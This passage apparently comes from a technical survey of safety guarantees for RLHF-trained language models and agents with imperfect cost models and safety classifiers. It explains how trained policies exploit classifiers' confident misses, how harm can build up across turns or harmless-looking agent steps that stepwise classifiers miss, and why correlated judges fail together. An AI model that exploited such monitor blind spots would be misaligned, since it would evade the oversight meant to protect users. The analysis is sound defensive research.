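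The new set was small, and the drop may be partly because public prompts had leaked into Qwen3Guard's training data. Either way, the 91% figure poorly predicted performance on new prompts. The drop also matters for the reinforcement-learning results above, because that study's main reference judge was another eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model.

Users can make this worse deliberately. Suppose a cost model misses 5% of harmful responses to familiar prompts and 60% of harmful responses to unusual prompts. If unusual prompts produce 1% of the harmful responses in the test, the overall miss rate is 5.6%. If people discover that these prompts work and use them until they produce half of the harmful responses, the miss rate rises to 32.5%, although neither the policy nor the cost model has changed.

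### Harm spread over several turns or actions

Most guarantees for language models cover one response to one prompt. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), safety research still mostly measures single responses, but conversations and tasks extend over more than one.

*TRACE* (2026) points out that even with a fixed error rate per turn, an error becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer. The same is true over the steps of a control task. With a 1% chance of an unsafe response per turn, the probability of at least one in 50 turns is 39% if failures are independent, and at most 50% even if they are not.

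The rate may also rise as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models with two harmful objectives. The rate of safe responses was high on the first turn but fell as low as 15% in longer conversations, so a single-turn test would have found few unsafe responses.

An agent that takes actions on a computer can cause harm through steps that each look harmless. Reading a private file and sending an email can each be part of a legitimate task, but together they can leak the file. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that existing safety classifiers typically judge each decision separately, which makes this kind of harm hard to detect. InferenceGuard's safety budget doesn't solve the problem if its cost model scores single steps, because the total cost stays at zero when every step is scored as zero.

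*OSGuard* (2026) compared how well safety classifiers judge single actions with how well they prevent harm. The best classifier judged 79.9% of single actions correctly. Without a classifier, an agent completed 62.2% of its tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. Adding the best classifier reduced unsafe completions only modestly and did not increase safe ones.

Some harm comes from the agent's failure to act, such as not sending a warning it should have sent. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that safety classifiers mainly detect forbidden actions. A penalty on flagged actions can't discourage an omission unless the cost model scores the whole task and accounts for what the agent was obliged to do.

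### Pessimistic costs and groups of cost models

When a cost model is uncertain, developers can assume that it underestimates harm. They can train several cost models and use the highest score, or add a margin where the models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes similar methods for reward models, where groups of models or deliberately low reward estimates make errors harder to exploit. Combining models can also improve labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a majority vote among different language models labelled harmful election-related posts better than any single model.

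Pessimism works only where the models disagree, and they often make the same mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 and another classifier, WildGuard, missed 16. Lee and colleagues would have expected Llama Guard 3 to miss only about three if the errors had been independent. On a later set of ten confident misses that people had labelled harmful, even the most advanced language models acting as judges caught at most one.

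In the worked example, suppose a second cost model catches half of the harm that the first one misses and adds no false alarms. With an extra reward of 0.3 and β = 0.1, harm settles at 12% instead of 21%. If the second model's errors were independent of the first's and it also caught 95% of harm, harm would settle at 1.3%.

HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint accounts only for the error that comes from sampling a limited number of responses. If the cost model consistently gives low scores to the harmful responses it misses, the standard deviation of the scores doesn't reveal the mistake. Chittepu and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the learned cost model, so making the constraint more pessimistic in this way doesn't extend the guarantee to real harm.

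### Stricter cut-offs

A developer can also flag outputs at a lower score. In the worked example, suppose a stricter cut-off catches 99% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. With the same extra reward, harm settles at 5.9% instead of 21%. But the policy loses access to a fifth of its harmless outputs, and probably to most answers about some legitimate topics.

Jev's users can send uncertain responses to a more expensive judge instead of flagging them. Raising the required confidence from 0.93 to 0.99 cut the confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but the second judge then had to check 63% of all responses, up from 19%. The extra checks only help if the second judge is better at the difficult cases. In the human audit, the second judge that Lee and colleagues used caught none of the ten confident misses.

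For an expected-cost constraint, the equivalent is to lower the limit d. Li and colleagues tried this with the standard pairwise model on the Goal task. It reduced the true cost but balanced reward and safety less well than their modified model. They also point out that a developer who learns the constraint from preferences doesn't know the true limit, and so can't tell how much to lower d.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

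A larger β directly slows the growth of missed harm. With an extra reward of 0.3, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts final harm from 21% to 1.7%. But the policy then gains less reward, and M must also rise to keep flagged outputs rare.

Wachi and colleagues propose a regulariser based on the χ² divergence, which makes an output's weight grow linearly with its reward rather than exponentially, as it does under KL regularisation. In the worked example with β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.3 leads to a harm rate of about 5%, compared with 21% under KL regularisation. With an extra reward of 1, the rate is about 14%, compared with 99.7%.

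They also prove a bound for any method that selects among outputs the filter has passed. Let κ be the harmful share of those outputs under the reference policy, and let C be the average factor by which the method raises an output's probability, averaged over the outputs it returns. The harmful share after selection is then at most

κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

In the worked example, κ is 1.3% and C is about 4, so the bound is 21%, which matches the exact answer. The bound doesn't depend on the number of draws. If C is 1, the bound equals κ, because limiting the movement can't remove the harm that the filter let through.

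The more cautious method is also not always safer. With the second reward model and 256 draws, it returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, versus 6.8% for taking the highest-reward response. That reward model tended to rank safe responses higher, so following it more closely led to fewer harmful responses.

### Retraining on new failures

If a cost model fails on new kinds of output, people can label those outputs and retrain it, which can help a great deal. *BraveGuard* (2026) generated examples of agents using computers and retrained three safety classifiers on them. In one set of tests, off-the-shelf classifiers averaged 38.8% accuracy, and the retrained ones reached 82.4%. On a separate benchmark, one of the retrained classifiers caught 95.2% of the unsafe examples.

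Retraining the cost model during reinforcement learning is especially useful because it adds labels for the current policy's outputs. Li and colleagues first trained a cost model on existing data and then updated it with small batches of new labels. On the Goal task, where the limit on true cost was 20, the true cost was 22.7 without the updates and 18.5 with them.

However, the new cost model has its own errors, and a policy trained against it can exploit those instead. Retraining also depends on someone noticing the failures, which is hardest when the cost model passes them with confidence. Any earlier guarantee referred to the old cost model, so developers have to repeat their checks after every change. This needn't be expensive when only the judge has changed. Lee and colleagues spent 14 cents rescoring 4,324 labelled examples with a new version of Jev, and found 29 confident misses instead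 of 30. But they also recommend repeating the training runs, since labelled examples from before training can't show what a policy will learn to exploit.

### Learning the constraint from preferences

Sometimes nobody can write down what counts as unsafe, even for a robot. Passengers may dislike a self-driving car's manoeuvres without being able to specify a limit on acceleration. In Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, people compare two runs and label each one as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm infers both the cost and the limit from their answers.

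PbCRL's main change is a "dead zone", which pushes the scores of unsafe runs above a positive value δ instead of just above 0, as in an ordinary cost model. This stretches the upper end of the cost distribution, so rare bad runs count for more in the average. In the example with ten runs, the learned average becomes positive once the bad run scores above 9.

The right δ depends on the true costs. In the experiments, 0.1 was too small, 2 made the policy overcautious, and 1 worked best. Li and colleagues could check these settings against the true cost, but a developer who needs this method doesn't have it. They therefore adjust δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that people label unsafe. But the shares can match even when the cost model mislabels runs. If 10 runs in 100 are unsafe and the cost model flags 5 of them plus 5 safe runs, both shares are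 10%, but the model misses half of the unsafe runs.

PbCRL also assumes that people's feedback contains no errors or inconsistencies, but the studies of annotators contradict this. Its results on language models are preliminary. With a one-billion-parameter model, PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, as judged by another language model.

### The case for guarantees about a stated cost model

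Researchers who prove guarantees about c can reply that they never claimed to solve the problem of defining harm. Ji and colleagues take the cost function as given and note that it could come from human feedback, an automatic verifier or a trained model. A developer with a better cost function can apply the same theorem to it.

Separating the two problems helps a developer decide what to fix. Suppose a test shows that the cost model flags at most 0.1% of a policy's outputs, but people find that 3% of the same kind of outputs are harmful. The cost model must be missing harmful outputs that make up at least 2.9% of the total. Raising the penalty M would not fix this, so the developer should work on the cost model. If the test had instead shown a flagged rate of 3%, the developer should first check the penalty or the training. Without a guarantee or a test for the flagged rate, the developer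 would have to guess which problem to work on.

The separation isn't complete, because training against a cost model changes how often it is wrong. A developer therefore can't measure the second term once, on the reference policy, and add it to a guarantee about the trained policy. People have to label a sample of the trained policy's unflagged outputs, using the prompts and interaction length the claim is meant to cover.

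The human check of CS-RLHF comes close to this. The cost model flagged 10.2% of the trained policy's responses and passed another 5.6% that were unsafe, so by the inequality, at most 15.8% of the responses to those prompts were harmful. If the developer had replaced every flagged response with a refusal, 5.6% of the prompts would still have received an unsafe answer.
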